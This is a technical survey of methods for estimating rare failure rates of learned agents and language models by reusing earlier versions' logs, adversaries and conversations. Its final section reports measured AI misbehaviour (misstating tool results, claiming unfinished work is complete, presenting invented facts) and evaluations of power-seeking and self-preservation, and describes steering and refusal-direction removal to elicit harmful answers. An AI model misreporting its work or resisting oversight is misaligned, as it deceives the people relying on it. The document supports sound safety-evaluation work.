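In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the overlap more directly by rerunning scenarios from three agents' training logs with the final version of each agent. One agent parked a car, one kept a humanoid upright, and one steered a car by camera in the DonkeyCar simulator. The percentages in the last three columns are approximate and calculated from their counts.

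| Agent | Failure rate in the log | Failure rate of the final agent | Old failures that now pass | Current failures that passed in the log | Chance of failing now, after an old failure or an old pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 2.6% | 1.4% | 60% | 30% | 40% or 0.5% |
| Humanoid | 7.0% | 6.6% | 59% | 57% | 41% or 4% |
| DonkeyCar | 11.5% | 12.8% | 38% | 44% | 62% or 6% |

Old failures are a useful guide, since a scenario that failed in the log is at least ten times as likely to fail now as one that passed. But as a predictor of the current agent's failures, the log has a recall of only about 70% for parking, 56% for DonkeyCar and 43% for the humanoid, so replaying old failures would miss the rest.

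Some of these changes come from randomness rather than training. The humanoid and DonkeyCar simulators give different outcomes when a run is repeated, each scenario ran only once with the final agent, and agents often add noise to their actions during training. A predictor can recognize dangerous scenarios that happened to pass in the log, so its recall may be higher than replay's. These agents fail in more than 1% of runs, and the overlap could be quite different for an agent that fails once in 100,000 runs.

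A more worrying example comes from *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026), which compares three variants of a model used in robots that refurbish laptops. The testers searched for small input changes that made one variant fail, then tried those changes on the other two. Changes found on one of the two weaker variants made the other fail 17% or 30% of the time, depending on which one they were found on. They made the most robust variant fail only 0.8% or 2.4% of the time, but changes found by searching on that variant made it fail 15% of the time. A tester who relied on the weaker variants' failures would have greatly underestimated how easily it could be made to fail. These were parallel variants rather than successive checkpoints, but a developer who reuses failures from earlier checkpoints is also testing a stronger agent with the failures of weaker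 ones.

Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022), in *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, tried the predictor on a simulated car that had to brake for an obstacle. On a uniform road, it needed an average of 6 episodes to find a failure, compared with about 10,700 for random testing. On a road with a patch of different friction, it needed 36, compared with about 22,300. But they warn that the predictor's performance varies widely and depends on how training went. Because agents don't improve steadily, earlier failures can stop being informative. Limiting how much the agent changed at each training step made little difference.

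They also fitted a mixture of bell-shaped densities to the training failures and drew new scenarios from it. This took 4 episodes on average on the road with the patch, but nearly 4,000 on the uniform road. They suggest that the training failures on the uniform road may have been far from the real ones. Alternating between the mixture and the predictor, and refitting the mixture to new failures, took 3 episodes on the uniform road and 5 on the road with the patch.

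### What limits the damage when the assumption fails

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that if the predictor underestimates how likely some failures are, a short test will often give a failure rate that is too low. They give three reasons why this may matter less in practice.

A predictor trained on weaker agents usually gives failure probabilities that are too high. This protects against missing a failure only if the predictions are also too high in scenarios where the current agent has a new weakness. If all predictions are too high by the same factor, the proposal distribution doesn't change.

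Their humanoid predictor also has a safeguard for unfamiliar scenarios. It finds the 32 most similar scenarios in the training records and predicts

f(x) = ( b + total weight of those that failed ) / ( 2b + total weight of all 32 )

The weights grow with similarity, and b is a positive number that the model learns. When a pose is far from all the records, the weights approach zero and the prediction approaches one half, so unfamiliar poses get more runs. But a new failure can also occur in a pose very similar to hundreds that earlier checkpoints handled well, and the formula gives such a failure a low probability.

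Their other safeguard is to run plain Monte Carlo alongside the guided test and use the plain estimate if the plain runs contain several failures. This takes at most twice as many runs as plain Monte Carlo alone. For a reliable agent, though, the plain runs will probably contain no failures. If the agent falls once in 110,000 episodes, 15,000 plain runs have an 87% chance of containing no falls, so the tester has to rely on the predictor when there is the least evidence to check it.

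### Newer predictors

Later work has mostly used training logs to search for failures. *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) presents Indago, a tool that trains a classifier on the log to predict failures. Indago repeatedly changes a scenario, often starting from an old failure, to raise its predicted failure probability, rather than picking the best of many random scenarios. In tests on parking, humanoid and driving agents, it found 50% more failures than the sampling method of Uesato and colleagues.

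Biagiola and Tonella's classifiers missed most of the failures in held-out records from the logs. Recall was 17% and precision 24% for parking, 48% and 62% for the humanoid, and 12% and 25% for driving. They preferred high precision because a search then wastes fewer runs on false alarms, and they accepted any recall of at least 10%. For estimating a failure rate, recall would matter more than precision. They also found that the best amount of early training data to discard varied from 10% to 50%, so it isn't obvious in advance which checkpoints are similar enough to be useful.

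If an agent rarely failed even during training, the log may contain too few failures to train a classifier. One of their driving agents, trained on easier tracks, had only 13 failures left in its log after they discarded the first 30%. They then trained the model to predict a measure of how close each episode came to failure, such as the car's greatest distance from the centre of the track.

A search that starts from old failures may also keep finding them again. In one of Xu and colleagues' DonkeyCar tests, such a search produced an average of 36.8 failures in 50 runs, but 33 were exact copies of scenarios that had already failed in training. To reduce such repetition, Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025), in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, extended Indago to favour scenarios unlike those it had already selected. They report up to 83% more distinct failures for the driving agent and 40% more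 for the parking agent.

Xu and colleagues use more of the log than Indago. They train a model on every recorded step to predict what the agent will observe and do, and whether the episode will end in failure. Given a new scenario, the model generates several possible episodes and averages their failure predictions. The table shows how many new failures the best search with this model found in 50 runs, excluding exact copies from the log.

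| Agent | With imagined episodes | Best earlier model and search | Random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 14.5 | 11.2 | 0.5 |
| Humanoid | 21.5 | 17.6 | at most 4 |
| DonkeyCar | 12.2 | 6.8 | fewer than 1 |

The DonkeyCar result for random testing is surprising. The final agent failed in 12.8% of the logged scenarios, so it should fail in about six of 50 similar scenarios. The log may cover harder tracks than the random generator produces. If so, the advantage over random testing depends heavily on the choice of scenarios.

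The imagined agent also differs slightly from the one under test, because the model learns to copy the actions in the training log, which come from many earlier versions. Xu and colleagues suggest using the current agent's own decisions in future work.

None of these newer studies estimates a failure rate. Xu and colleagues deliberately train their model on extra failures, so its scores are not reliable probabilities, and they use the scores only to rank scenarios. Importance sampling could still correct for this, but they did not try it. The evidence for estimating rare failure rates with a predictor trained on earlier checkpoints therefore still comes mainly from the two tasks in the 2018 paper.

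### Transferring a learned search between versions

The predictors above choose a scenario before the run begins. The adversary in Koren and colleagues' crosswalk tests instead chose disturbances at every step, and learned how to choose them by trial and error. Training a new adversary for each version of an agent takes many simulator runs, and *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) calls repeated testing of frequently retrained systems a critical bottleneck. In *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation*, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) tried to reuse adversaries trained against earlier versions of an agent.

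Each adversary is a neural network Q that estimates the future reward for every disturbance it could choose in the current state s. Corso and Kochenderfer compared three ways of reusing these networks. The simplest, fine-tuning, takes the network from the previous version and retrains only its last layer. The second combines the networks from all k earlier versions with a new one:

Q(s) = w₀(s) Q_new(s) + w₁(s) Q₁(s) + … + w_k(s) Q_k(s)

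The weights w add up to 1 and depend on the state, so the adversary can learn to use each old network in the states where it helps and the new network elsewhere. The third method also learns to translate the inputs and outputs of each old network. For example, if one car has a blind spot on its left and the next has one on its right, an old strategy may work after a left-right reflection.

They tested four series of agents. In the first two, an agent had to reach a goal on a grid while avoiding a moving adversary. In the other two, a car with a blind spot had to avoid a pedestrian.

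| Series | Difference between versions | Training steps to match an adversary trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, improving agent | Ten stages of training | Up to 50% fewer with combined networks |
| Grid, different agents | Different walls and rewards | More with combined networks, up to 50% fewer with translation |
| Car, improving agent | Blind spot shrinks from 30° to 6° | Over ten times fewer in some cases |
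| Car, different agents | Blind spots differ in direction and width | Often far fewer with translation than without |

Old adversaries gave the search a better start in all four series. For the improving agents, this advantage shrank as the agents became more reliable, and failures of reliable agents take the most runs to find.

Transfer sometimes made the search worse. In three of the four series, fine-tuning performed worse than training an adversary from scratch for the same number of steps. Corso and Kochenderfer suggest that the old network may not have learnt features useful for the next agent, and that retraining one layer wasn't enough to fix this. Combining old networks without translation slowed the search on the grid when the agents were very different. Translation removed that problem, but for the improving grid agent it was slightly slower than combining the networks without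 it.

The comparison doesn't count the training of adversaries against earlier versions of the agent, on the grounds that a developer would have tested those versions anyway. It measures how well an adversary causes failures and, in the car tests, how likely its disturbances are, but it gives no failure rate. The grid and the rule-based car are much simpler than most current agents, and no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested this kind of transfer on newer agents.

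## Can results from earlier versions count towards the new version's failure rate?

Old failures can help a tester choose new runs, but a tester with a million stored runs of the previous version may also want to count those results in the new version's estimate. This requires correcting for the difference between the versions. If the old version fails in 0.0002 of runs and the new one in 0.0001, combining a million runs of each without a correction gives a rate of 0.00015, which is wrong for both.

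### Reweighting stored runs

The correction is easiest to derive for an agent that chooses its actions at random, with probabilities that depend on what it has observed. The probability of a whole run is then a product of factors for the environment's random events and factors for the agent's choices. If the simulator and the stated distribution stay the same, the environment's factors are equal for both versions and cancel in the ratio. A stored run of the old version therefore has the importance weight

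w = [P_new(a₁ | o₁) / P_old(a₁ | o₁)] × … × [P_new(a_T | o_T) / P_old(a_T | o_T)]

where a_t is the action at step t and o_t is everything the agent has observed by then. The new version's estimated failure rate is the average of I × w over the stored runs. This is importance sampling with the old version as the proposal. Researchers call it off-policy evaluation, because a "policy" is an agent's rule for choosing actions.

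Suppose a car collides only after turning late across traffic, and one late turn in ten ends in a collision. The old version turns late in 1% of runs and the new one in 0.1%, and they make all other choices with the same probabilities. Their failure rates are therefore 0.001 and 0.0001. In 100,000 stored runs, the old version has about 100 collisions, each with a weight of 0.1, so the estimate for the new version is 100 × 0.1/100,000, or 0.0001. This estimate has a relative error of 10% and requires no runs of the new version, whereas plain Monte Carlo would need a million to be as accurate.

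*Effective Evaluation Using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (Agarwal, Basu and colleagues, 2017) studies the simplest case, in which the system makes one choice per run. For example, a website picks an advert for each visitor and records whether the visitor clicks. If it also records the probability with which it picked each advert, its owner can estimate how a different selection rule would have performed, without trying that rule on any visitors.

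The estimate is unbiased if the old version had some chance of taking every action that could lead the new one to a failure. Agarwal and colleagues suggest keeping the probability of every action above a small minimum to ensure this. That is easy when the agent is choosing adverts, but it would make a self-driving car occasionally steer at random, which few developers would want.

A deterministic agent takes each action with a probability of 0 or 1. A stored run has a weight of 1 if the new version would have chosen the same action at every step, and 0 otherwise. The estimate therefore leaves out every failure that follows from a new action. If the new version brakes slightly harder than the old one at every step, no stored run matches it, and the estimate is zero however often the new version crashes.

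Reweighting can also fail for random agents, because small differences multiply over a long run, just as they do for disturbances.

### Adding a model of the outcome

Doubly robust estimators combine the weights with a model that predicts how likely each action is to end in failure. Luo and colleagues describe them as importance sampling with such a model as a control variate. For a single decision, the estimator is

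estimate = (1/n) Σ { f_new(xᵢ) + wᵢ [ Iᵢ − f(xᵢ, aᵢ) ] }

where f(x, a) is the predicted failure probability after action a in scenario x, and f_new(x) is the average prediction over the actions that the new version might take. If the weights are right, the second term removes the model's errors on average. If the model is right, the bracket averages zero and errors in the weights do no harm. The estimate is therefore correct on average if either the weights or the model are right.

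This protects against bias but may reduce the variance only a little when failures are rare. In the late-turn example, a perfect model would predict a 10% chance of collision after each late turn. It would cut the variance of the reweighted estimate by only 10%, because it can't predict which late turns end in a collision.

### Pooling runs from several versions

Suppose the tester adds 100,000 runs of the new version to the 100,000 old ones, which gives about ten more collisions. If the tester gives each old collision a weight of 0.1 and each new one a weight of 1, then averages over all 200,000 runs, the relative error is 17%, worse than the 10% from the old runs alone. The error rises because the ten new collisions account for half of the estimate but about 90% of its variance.

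Multiple importance sampling avoids this by treating all the runs as one sample from a mixture of the versions. With n_k runs of version k and n runs in total, each run has the weight

w(run) = P_new(run) / [ (n₁/n) P₁(run) + … + (n_K/n) P_K(run) ]

where P_k(run) is the product of the probabilities with which version k would have chosen the recorded actions. A late turn now has a weight of 0.001/(0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.001), or 0.18, whichever version made it. All 110 collisions count equally, and the error falls to 9.5%.

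The mixture also relaxes the overlap condition, because only one of the versions needs to have some chance of taking each action. If the new version sometimes fails after an action that the old version never took, those failures appear in the new runs, and each gets a weight of 2.

Old results can still make a pooled estimate worse. Agarwal and colleagues give an example in which the right choice earns 10 and the wrong one earns 1. The new policy makes the right choice 80% of the time, one old policy 90% and the other 20%. The log contains one run from each old policy. With separate weights, the variance of the estimate is 64.27, and discarding the run from the 20% policy cuts it to 4.27. By the same formulas, mixture weights would give a variance of about 12.4, which is still higher than if the run were discarded.

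This risk almost disappears for rare failures if the pool includes runs of the new version, which act like the defensive share in a proposal. When p is 0.0001, pooling can then raise the variance by at most 0.01% compared with using the new runs alone.

### Green simulation

Feng and Staum (2017), in *Green Simulation*, apply this kind of reuse to simulations that companies run repeatedly with updated inputs, usually discarding the old results each time. They tested the mixture weights on an insurance bond that pays out less after heavy hurricane losses, and on the risk of large losses from two loans.

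| | Hurricane bond | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tests | 100, one every six months | 52, one a week |
| Runs per test | 100 | 1,000 |
| Variance after the last test with mixture weights, compared with new runs alone | Over 61 times lower | Over 17 times lower |
| Variance with separate weights, compared with new runs alone | Lower | Higher |

The hurricane forecasts vary around a long-run average, so old runs stay relevant, while the values of the borrowing companies in the loan problem drift further from where they started over time. With separate weights, the variance in the loan problem fell over the first six weeks but began to rise again after about 20. Feng and Staum also tried weighting each old test by its estimated variance. This did badly in both problems once they had many tests, because a test whose variance they had underestimated got too much weight.

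In *Replicated Computations Results (RCR) Report for "Green Simulation"*, Nelson (2017) reproduced all the experimental results. But those results are not evidence about very rare events, because hurricane losses exceed the bond's limit about 18% of the time with average inputs.

Feng and Staum assume that the changing inputs affect only the probability of each random event, not its consequences. A test of an agent meets this condition if the agent stays the same and only the distribution of scenarios changes. For example, if new traffic data show that rain is twice as common as the developer had thought, each stored run in the rain gets double weight. This works even for a deterministic agent. But an update to a deterministic agent changes what happens in the same scenario, and no ratio of scenario probabilities can correct for that.

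Their weights also require the probability of every run under every version, so a developer who wants to pool runs must keep a working copy of each old version and a record of everything it observed during its runs. If the simulator is slow, calculating these probabilities takes far less computation than repeating the runs.

### Using the old outcome as a control variate

A tester who can't use action probabilities can still compare outcomes. In a paired run, the tester runs the new version in a stored scenario, using the same random seeds. Suppose the old version fails with probability 0.0002, the new one fails with probability 0.0001, and both fail in the same scenario with probability 0.00008. In a million scenarios, the update fixes 120 failures and introduces 20.

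The tester may only want to know whether the update made the agent safer. The average paired difference estimates the change:

change = (1/n) Σ [ I_new(xᵢ) − I_old(xᵢ) ]

The difference is −1 for a fixed failure, 1 for a new failure and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.00012 + 0.00002, or 0.00014. If the two versions are tested independently, their variances add up to 0.0003. Pairing cuts the variance by about half because the 80 shared failures cancel. The expected change of −0.0001 is two standard errors from zero with 56,000 pairs, whereas independent tests need 120,000 runs of each version.

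The comparison is different if the old version has already had a very long test and its failure rate is known. A separate test of the new version then estimates the change with a variance of only 0.0001 per run, less than the 0.00014 of the paired difference. As with a cheap simulator, the tester should subtract only part of the old outcome:

estimate = (1/n) Σ [ I_new(xᵢ) − β I_old(xᵢ) ] + β p_old

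The best β is again close to the precision, which here is the share of old failures that the new version repeats, 40%. The variance falls to 0.000068, so estimating the new failure rate with a 10% error takes 680,000 new runs instead of a million.

This saving requires many more stored runs than new ones. With ten million stored runs, the tester needs about 702,000 new runs, but with only a million stored runs, the tester still needs the full million new runs and saves nothing. Running the old version again just for this purpose is never worthwhile, since each run takes as much compute as a run of the new version.

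If the old version fails ten times as often as the new one, the difference in failure rates limits the variance reduction to 10%. But the old failures can still make an excellent proposal distribution. A million stored runs at a failure rate of 0.001 contain about 1,000 failures. If the new version fails only where the old one did, rerunning those 1,000 scenarios produces about 100 failures. Dividing those 100 failures by the million stored runs gives the new version's failure rate with a relative error of about 10%. Plain Monte Carlo would need a thousand times as many new runs to achieve the same accuracy.

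These reruns can't find regressions, which are scenarios that the old version passed and the new one fails. In the first example, these are the 20 new failures per million scenarios. The tester needs ordinary runs to measure regressions, as with failures that a cheap simulator misses.

Estimating only the changes also becomes less accurate over a series of releases. If the estimated changes have independent errors, each with a standard error of 0.00001, their total after ten releases has a standard error of about 0.00003, nearly a third of a failure rate of 0.0001.

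Luo and colleagues suggest using logs from an earlier policy as a control variate, but their driving and robot experiments, described earlier, pair different kinds of test rather than different versions of an agent.

### Sparse control variates

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates*, get control variates from the proposals used to build the test, rather than from stored outcomes. They aimed to use one set of proposals for many different vehicles and adapt the estimate to each vehicle after its test.

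In the test, the automated car drives in the right lane and catches up with two cars in the left lane. The second of these may cut in front of the automated car, and the run fails if the automated car hits it from behind. A run lasts up to 20 seconds in steps of 0.1 seconds, so more than 1,400 numbers describe it. The behaviour of the other cars follows data from real driving in Ann Arbor, Michigan.

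To build dangerous scenarios, the tester needs some idea of how the automated car will react. Yang and colleagues used three surrogate drivers, simple equations that stand in for the car under test. At each step, each surrogate predicts how likely a crash is after each action that the car that may cut in could take. The tester makes the dangerous actions more common at the few moments when a crash is possible, and leaves everything else at its natural probability. An earlier version of the driving software could also serve as a surrogate, though Yang and colleagues did not try this.

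Each surrogate gives its own proposal q_j, and the test draws from their mixture q. The control variates are

c_j(x) = q_j(x)/q(x) − 1

which average exactly zero over the mixture, as in Owen and Zhou's method for defensive mixtures. After the test, a linear regression fits the weighted results to them:

I(x) π(x)/q(x) ≈ η + β₁c₁(x) + … + β_J c_J(x)

The intercept η is the estimated failure rate, and the regression adapts to the car under test. If the first surrogate brakes exactly like that car and its proposal is the ideal one, q₁ = Iπ/p, then every weighted result equals p q₁/q, which is p + p c₁. The regression then gives an intercept of p with no scatter, even though the other two surrogates supplied many of the scenarios. For a different car, it gives more weight to whichever surrogates resemble that car.

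A long run has too many control variates, because any of the proposals could have supplied the action at each step. A ten-second run at ten steps per second has 100 steps, so ten proposals give 10¹⁰⁰ combinations. The sparse method uses only the critical moments, when the tester changed the probabilities. It groups the runs by their number of critical moments and fits a separate regression in each group. With three surrogates and nine critical moments, there are at most 3⁹, or 19,683, combinations.

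The table gives the number of runs needed to reach a 90% confidence interval of plus or minus 30%, averaged over 200 reshufflings of the results. The car under test was identical to one of the surrogates.

| Method | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| Natural driving | 120 million |
| Mixture of proposals | 8.7 million |
| With sparse control variates | 1.3 million |

The figure for natural driving implies about one crash in four million runs. Control variates reduced the number of runs by a factor of 7.7 to 13.4 for 11 other cars, made by changing one setting of the tested driver model. The factor was 7.3 for a driver model with separately calibrated settings and lowest, at 6.8, for the car identical to a surrogate. A mismatch between the car and the surrogates makes both estimates less efficient, especially the one without control variates. *Adaptive Testing for Connected and Automated Vehicles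 with Sparse Control Variates* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2022) reports a factor of about 30 in a simpler overtaking test.

A step in the longer paper's algorithm casts doubt on its figures. Within a group of runs that share the same number of critical moments, the exact average of each control variate depends on how often its proposal produces that number. The printed algorithm subtracts the sample averages instead of these exact averages. A least-squares fit always passes through the sample averages, so the intercept is then the ordinary average of the weighted results. Adding up the groups therefore gives the same estimate as importance sampling without control variates.

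Only the calculated error shrinks, because the algorithm computes it from the scatter left after the regression. If the experiments followed the printed algorithm, the reported savings reflect a smaller calculated error, not a more accurate estimate. A tester using the method should subtract the exact averages, or averages from a much larger separate sample, and check the calculated error against the spread of results from repeated tests.

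### When old failures have shaped the new version

Feng and Staum also assume that the results of old tests do not influence later inputs. Agent developers routinely violate this assumption because they use failures to repair the agent.

Suppose the old version failed in 200 of a million scenarios, and the developer trained the new version on those 200. The new version would fail in 40% of the old version's failures that it hasn't seen, but it fails in only 10% of the 200 it was trained on, or 20 scenarios. Rerunning the 200 therefore gives a shared failure rate of 0.00002 instead of 0.00008. Even if the tester measures the 0.00002 from regressions perfectly, the estimated total is 0.00004, less than half the true rate of 0.0001. The million scenarios are not a fair sample for the new version because it has learnt from their results.

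Reweighting has the same problem. Training makes the new version less likely to repeat the actions that came before the recorded failures, so those failures get less weight even if the agent is no safer in similar scenarios outside the log.

*Green Simulation Optimization Using Likelihood Ratio Estimators* (Eckman and Feng, 2018) demonstrates the bias with a small example. A first test has a single run, whose result is 1 or 0 with equal probability. After a 1, the developer usually picks a second design that gives a 1 with probability 2/3, and after a 0, usually one that gives a 1 with probability 1/3. The developer then runs the second design once and averages its result with the reweighted first result. This estimate averages 0.86 for the design whose true probability is 0.67, and 0.25 for the design whose true probability is 0.33. If a 1 usually led to the design with the lower probability,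 the estimate for that design would average 0.43, which is too high. The direction of the bias therefore depends on how the developer responds to the results.

In principle, the tester could remove the bias by using the probability of each old result given the design that followed. But Eckman and Feng point out that calculating this requires knowing the distribution of results, and a tester who knew that wouldn't need to simulate. For an agent, the tester would also need to know how training would have gone if the old tests had turned out differently. In Eckman and Feng's examples, more runs in each test reduced the bias.

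A practical solution is to divide the 200 failures at random before training and use only half for the repair. The new version then fails in about 40 of the other 100. Counting each of these failures twice gives the correct shared failure rate of 0.00008, with an error of about 15%. Near copies of a scenario must go into the same half, or the agent will in effect have trained on the test. Once the developer uses the second half for another repair, that half can no longer give an unbiased estimate for later versions. Fresh scenarios drawn from the stated distribution after training are the safest choice, and they can also reveal regressions.

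Developers often keep failures and delete most of the runs that passed, which makes the remaining scenarios unrepresentative even if nobody trains on them. Luo and colleagues suggest treating such targeted collection as a form of importance sampling. This works if the developer recorded the probability of keeping each run, because the tester can divide each result by that probability. For example, if the developer keeps all 200 failures and a random 1% of the passes, each kept pass counts 100 times and the estimate is unbiased. But about 82% of such collections contain none of the 20 regressions, because the earlier version passed those scenarios and each had only a 1% chance of being kept.

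Choosing between versions causes a similar bias, even if none of them was trained on failures. Suppose ten versions all have a true failure rate of 0.0001, and each is tested on a separate set of 100,000 scenarios. They average ten failures each, but the version with the fewest typically has five or six. If a developer picks that version and reports its failure rate from the same test, the reported rate will typically be about 45% too low. The chosen version needs a new test on scenarios that weren't used to choose it.

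## Do these methods carry over to language-model agents?

These methods carry over only in part. Importance sampling from a less safe version of a model has worked for single responses, and OpenAI has forecast how often its new chat models misbehave by having them continue conversations begun with earlier models. For agents that take many steps with tools, there is hardly any evidence on how well a cheap test reproduces the agent failures seen in a realistic one.

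In a language-model agent, the model writes a command, a tool runs it and returns the result, and the model reads the result before writing the next command. The expensive test is to do a full run in a realistic environment and then check the outcome. For an agent that maintains a company's servers, the tester could set up a copy of the servers before each run and check afterwards whether the agent deleted anything it should have kept. The table lists some cheaper sources of evidence, with invented examples of failures they could miss.

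| Cheap source | What it replaces | A failure it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tools imitated by a language model | Real tools, files and accounts | A deletion after a real command stops halfway |
| A short dialogue or multiple-choice question | A run of many steps | A mistake that builds up over 50 steps |
| An automated grader | A human reviewer or a check of the servers | A deletion that the agent's final report leaves out |
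| A smaller or less safe model | The model under test | A mistake that only the tested model makes |
| Conversations with an earlier version | The new version's own conversations | A problem that the new version's earlier steps caused |

### No agreed distribution of scenarios

Traffic data can show how often another car cuts in at a given distance, but there is no standard distribution for an agent's scenarios. These are mostly text, including the user's request, file contents and tool outputs.

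Small changes in wording can greatly change how often a model gives a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer about once in eight million attempts, compared with 28% of attempts for the riskiest rewrite.

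A failure rate means little until the tester has fixed how often each prompt wording occurs. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) fixes a reference distribution of prompts, then approaches the failures through stages of increasing severity, much like the staged methods for simulators. The resulting rate applies to that reference distribution, which may differ from the prompts users type.

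### Sampling from a less safe version

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and chooses each one at random from a probability distribution. The same request can therefore get a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When it chose tokens at random and had 10,000 attempts at each request, it gave a harmful answer at least once to 74% of them.

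To estimate such probabilities with fewer samples, they used importance sampling, drawing answers from an unsafe version of the same model (the proposal). They made this version by steering, which meant adding a multiple of the average difference between the model's internal activations on unsafe and safe examples to its activations as it wrote. They weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the model being tested (the target) divided by its probability under the unsafe version, which makes the estimate unbiased.

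The estimate from 1,000 samples per request generally agreed with plain Monte Carlo estimates from 10,000, and the method reportedly needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall. These counts exclude the samples used to choose the proposal.

The comparison is weak for the rarest answers. At a probability of 0.0001, the reference from 10,000 plain samples has a relative error of about 100%. Angell and colleagues also left out requests for which the reference was zero. If the true probability is 0.00001, the reference is above zero only about 10% of the time, and it is then at least ten times too high. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², which is far too low to check with 10,000 samples. An estimate this low could also mean that the unsafe version never produced the harmful answers that the target is most likely to give.

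Every token multiplies the weight by another factor, so the weights vary enormously for long outputs, as they do for long simulator runs. With the earlier second moment of 1.05 per factor, the weight for a 500-token output has a second moment of about 40 billion. Angell and colleagues limit this growth by mixing the target's probabilities into the proposal at every token and by switching to the target after the first few tokens, so all later factors equal 1.

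Mixing at every token limits the weights much less than a defensive mixture over whole responses. With equal shares, each token can contribute a factor as high as 2, so the weight of a 100-token answer can reach 2¹⁰⁰. If the tester steers only the first ten tokens, the weight can't exceed 1,024. This may be enough for a chat model, because a refusal often begins in the first few words. But an agent may go wrong 40,000 tokens into a run, so the tester would have to know which step to steer.

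Angell and colleagues give a formula for multi-turn conversations with a simulated user but do not test it. Their method also needs the model's internal activations, which outside testers of commercial models usually cannot access.

In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri estimated a rare failure rate without using weights. They used Qwen 3 4B and a version of it with the internal direction associated with refusal removed. At each token, they blended the two models' scores for the possible next tokens, giving the original a share α. They measured how often the blend complied with a harmful request at several values of α, fitted a straight line to the logarithm of that rate, and extended the line to α = 1, which corresponds to the original model.

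For example, if the blend complies 10% of the time at α = 0.6 and 1% at α = 0.7, extending the line to α = 1 gives a rate of one in 100,000. This extrapolation can be biased, and it magnifies small errors in the measured rates. If the second rate were 2%, the estimate would be 16 times higher. Fitting more points reduces this sensitivity but doesn't guarantee that the true rates follow a straight line.

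The saving of up to 30 times is for ranking requests, not for estimating their rates accurately. Pernice and Aranguri took requests that the model never complied with in 100 attempts, and tested how well each method separated those it complied with at least once in 100,000 attempts from those it never did. Their method also beat importance sampling, but the version of importance sampling they tested used the model without refusals as its proposal and did not tune it as Angell and colleagues had.

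A reader's comment on their post describes how both approaches can miss a failure. Suppose the tested model calls the user a "numbskull" once in a million runs and a "buffoon" once in 100,000, while the unsafe version often says "numbskull" but almost never "buffoon". Extrapolation would then find only "numbskull" and give an insult rate about 11 times too low. Importance sampling would also almost never draw "buffoon", which is a type B failure for this pair of models.

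ARC's earlier paper *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* compares importance sampling with extrapolation from a model's internal activations in an even simpler setting, where the output is a single token.

### Forecasting the worst of many queries

A model may pass a test with 1,000 queries and still fail after release, when it receives millions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small set of queries to forecast the highest failure probability in a larger set. They calculate each query's probability p of producing the unwanted output, take the ten highest values and fit a straight line relating −log(−log p) to the logarithm of the number of queries.

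Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the method assumes it will do so again with every further tenfold increase in queries. It therefore predicts about 0.002 for the worst of 10,000 queries and 0.02 for the worst of 100,000.

In their main tests, Jones and colleagues used requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured value. Across all settings, 72% were within a factor of ten and 34% were too low. To limit computation, they mostly calculated the probability of one fixed harmful sentence or keyword, which misses other wordings of the same instructions.

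Jones and colleagues also studied power-seeking and self-preservation, using 100,000 system prompts that gave the model different jobs. Their estimates of the highest probability of choosing the bad option were off by 0.05 on average. The model was answering multiple-choice questions, though, and they warn that such answers may not match what a model does when it writes freely. They did not compare the answers with an agent's actions.

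All these forecasts are extrapolations, checked on held-out queries from the same source. None was compared with a rate measured after release, and the method assumes that users will send the same mix of queries as the tester.

### Continuing an older model's conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, does make that comparison. The scenarios are real conversations with the previous model, stripped of identifying details. The new model writes the next response at a randomly chosen point, and an automated grader checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the same grader checks the new model's real conversations. OpenAI's safety report *GPT-5.4 Thinking* describes a pilot of the method with conversations from GPT-5.2.

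The table shows six of the 20 rates, per 100,000 responses. Williams and colleagues finalized these forecasts after the release of GPT-5.4 but before they looked at its real rates.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claiming that unfinished work is complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
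| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator but presenting it as a search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Supporting extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The forecasts were usually right about whether a rate would rise or fall. Over three releases, the rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases, and the forecasts got the direction right in 12. OpenAI's usual tests, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, got it right in seven. But for GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same worked about as well overall. The forecasts were closer in only 11 of 20 categories, though they did better where rates changed a lot.

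The method is plain Monte Carlo on a slightly wrong distribution. Its estimate is unbiased for the new model's next response in the old model's conversations, but after release the new model's own earlier responses will have shaped the conversation. If h is the conversation so far and f_new(h) is the new model's chance of failing next, the bias is

bias = Σ [ P_old(h) − P_new(h) ] f_new(h)

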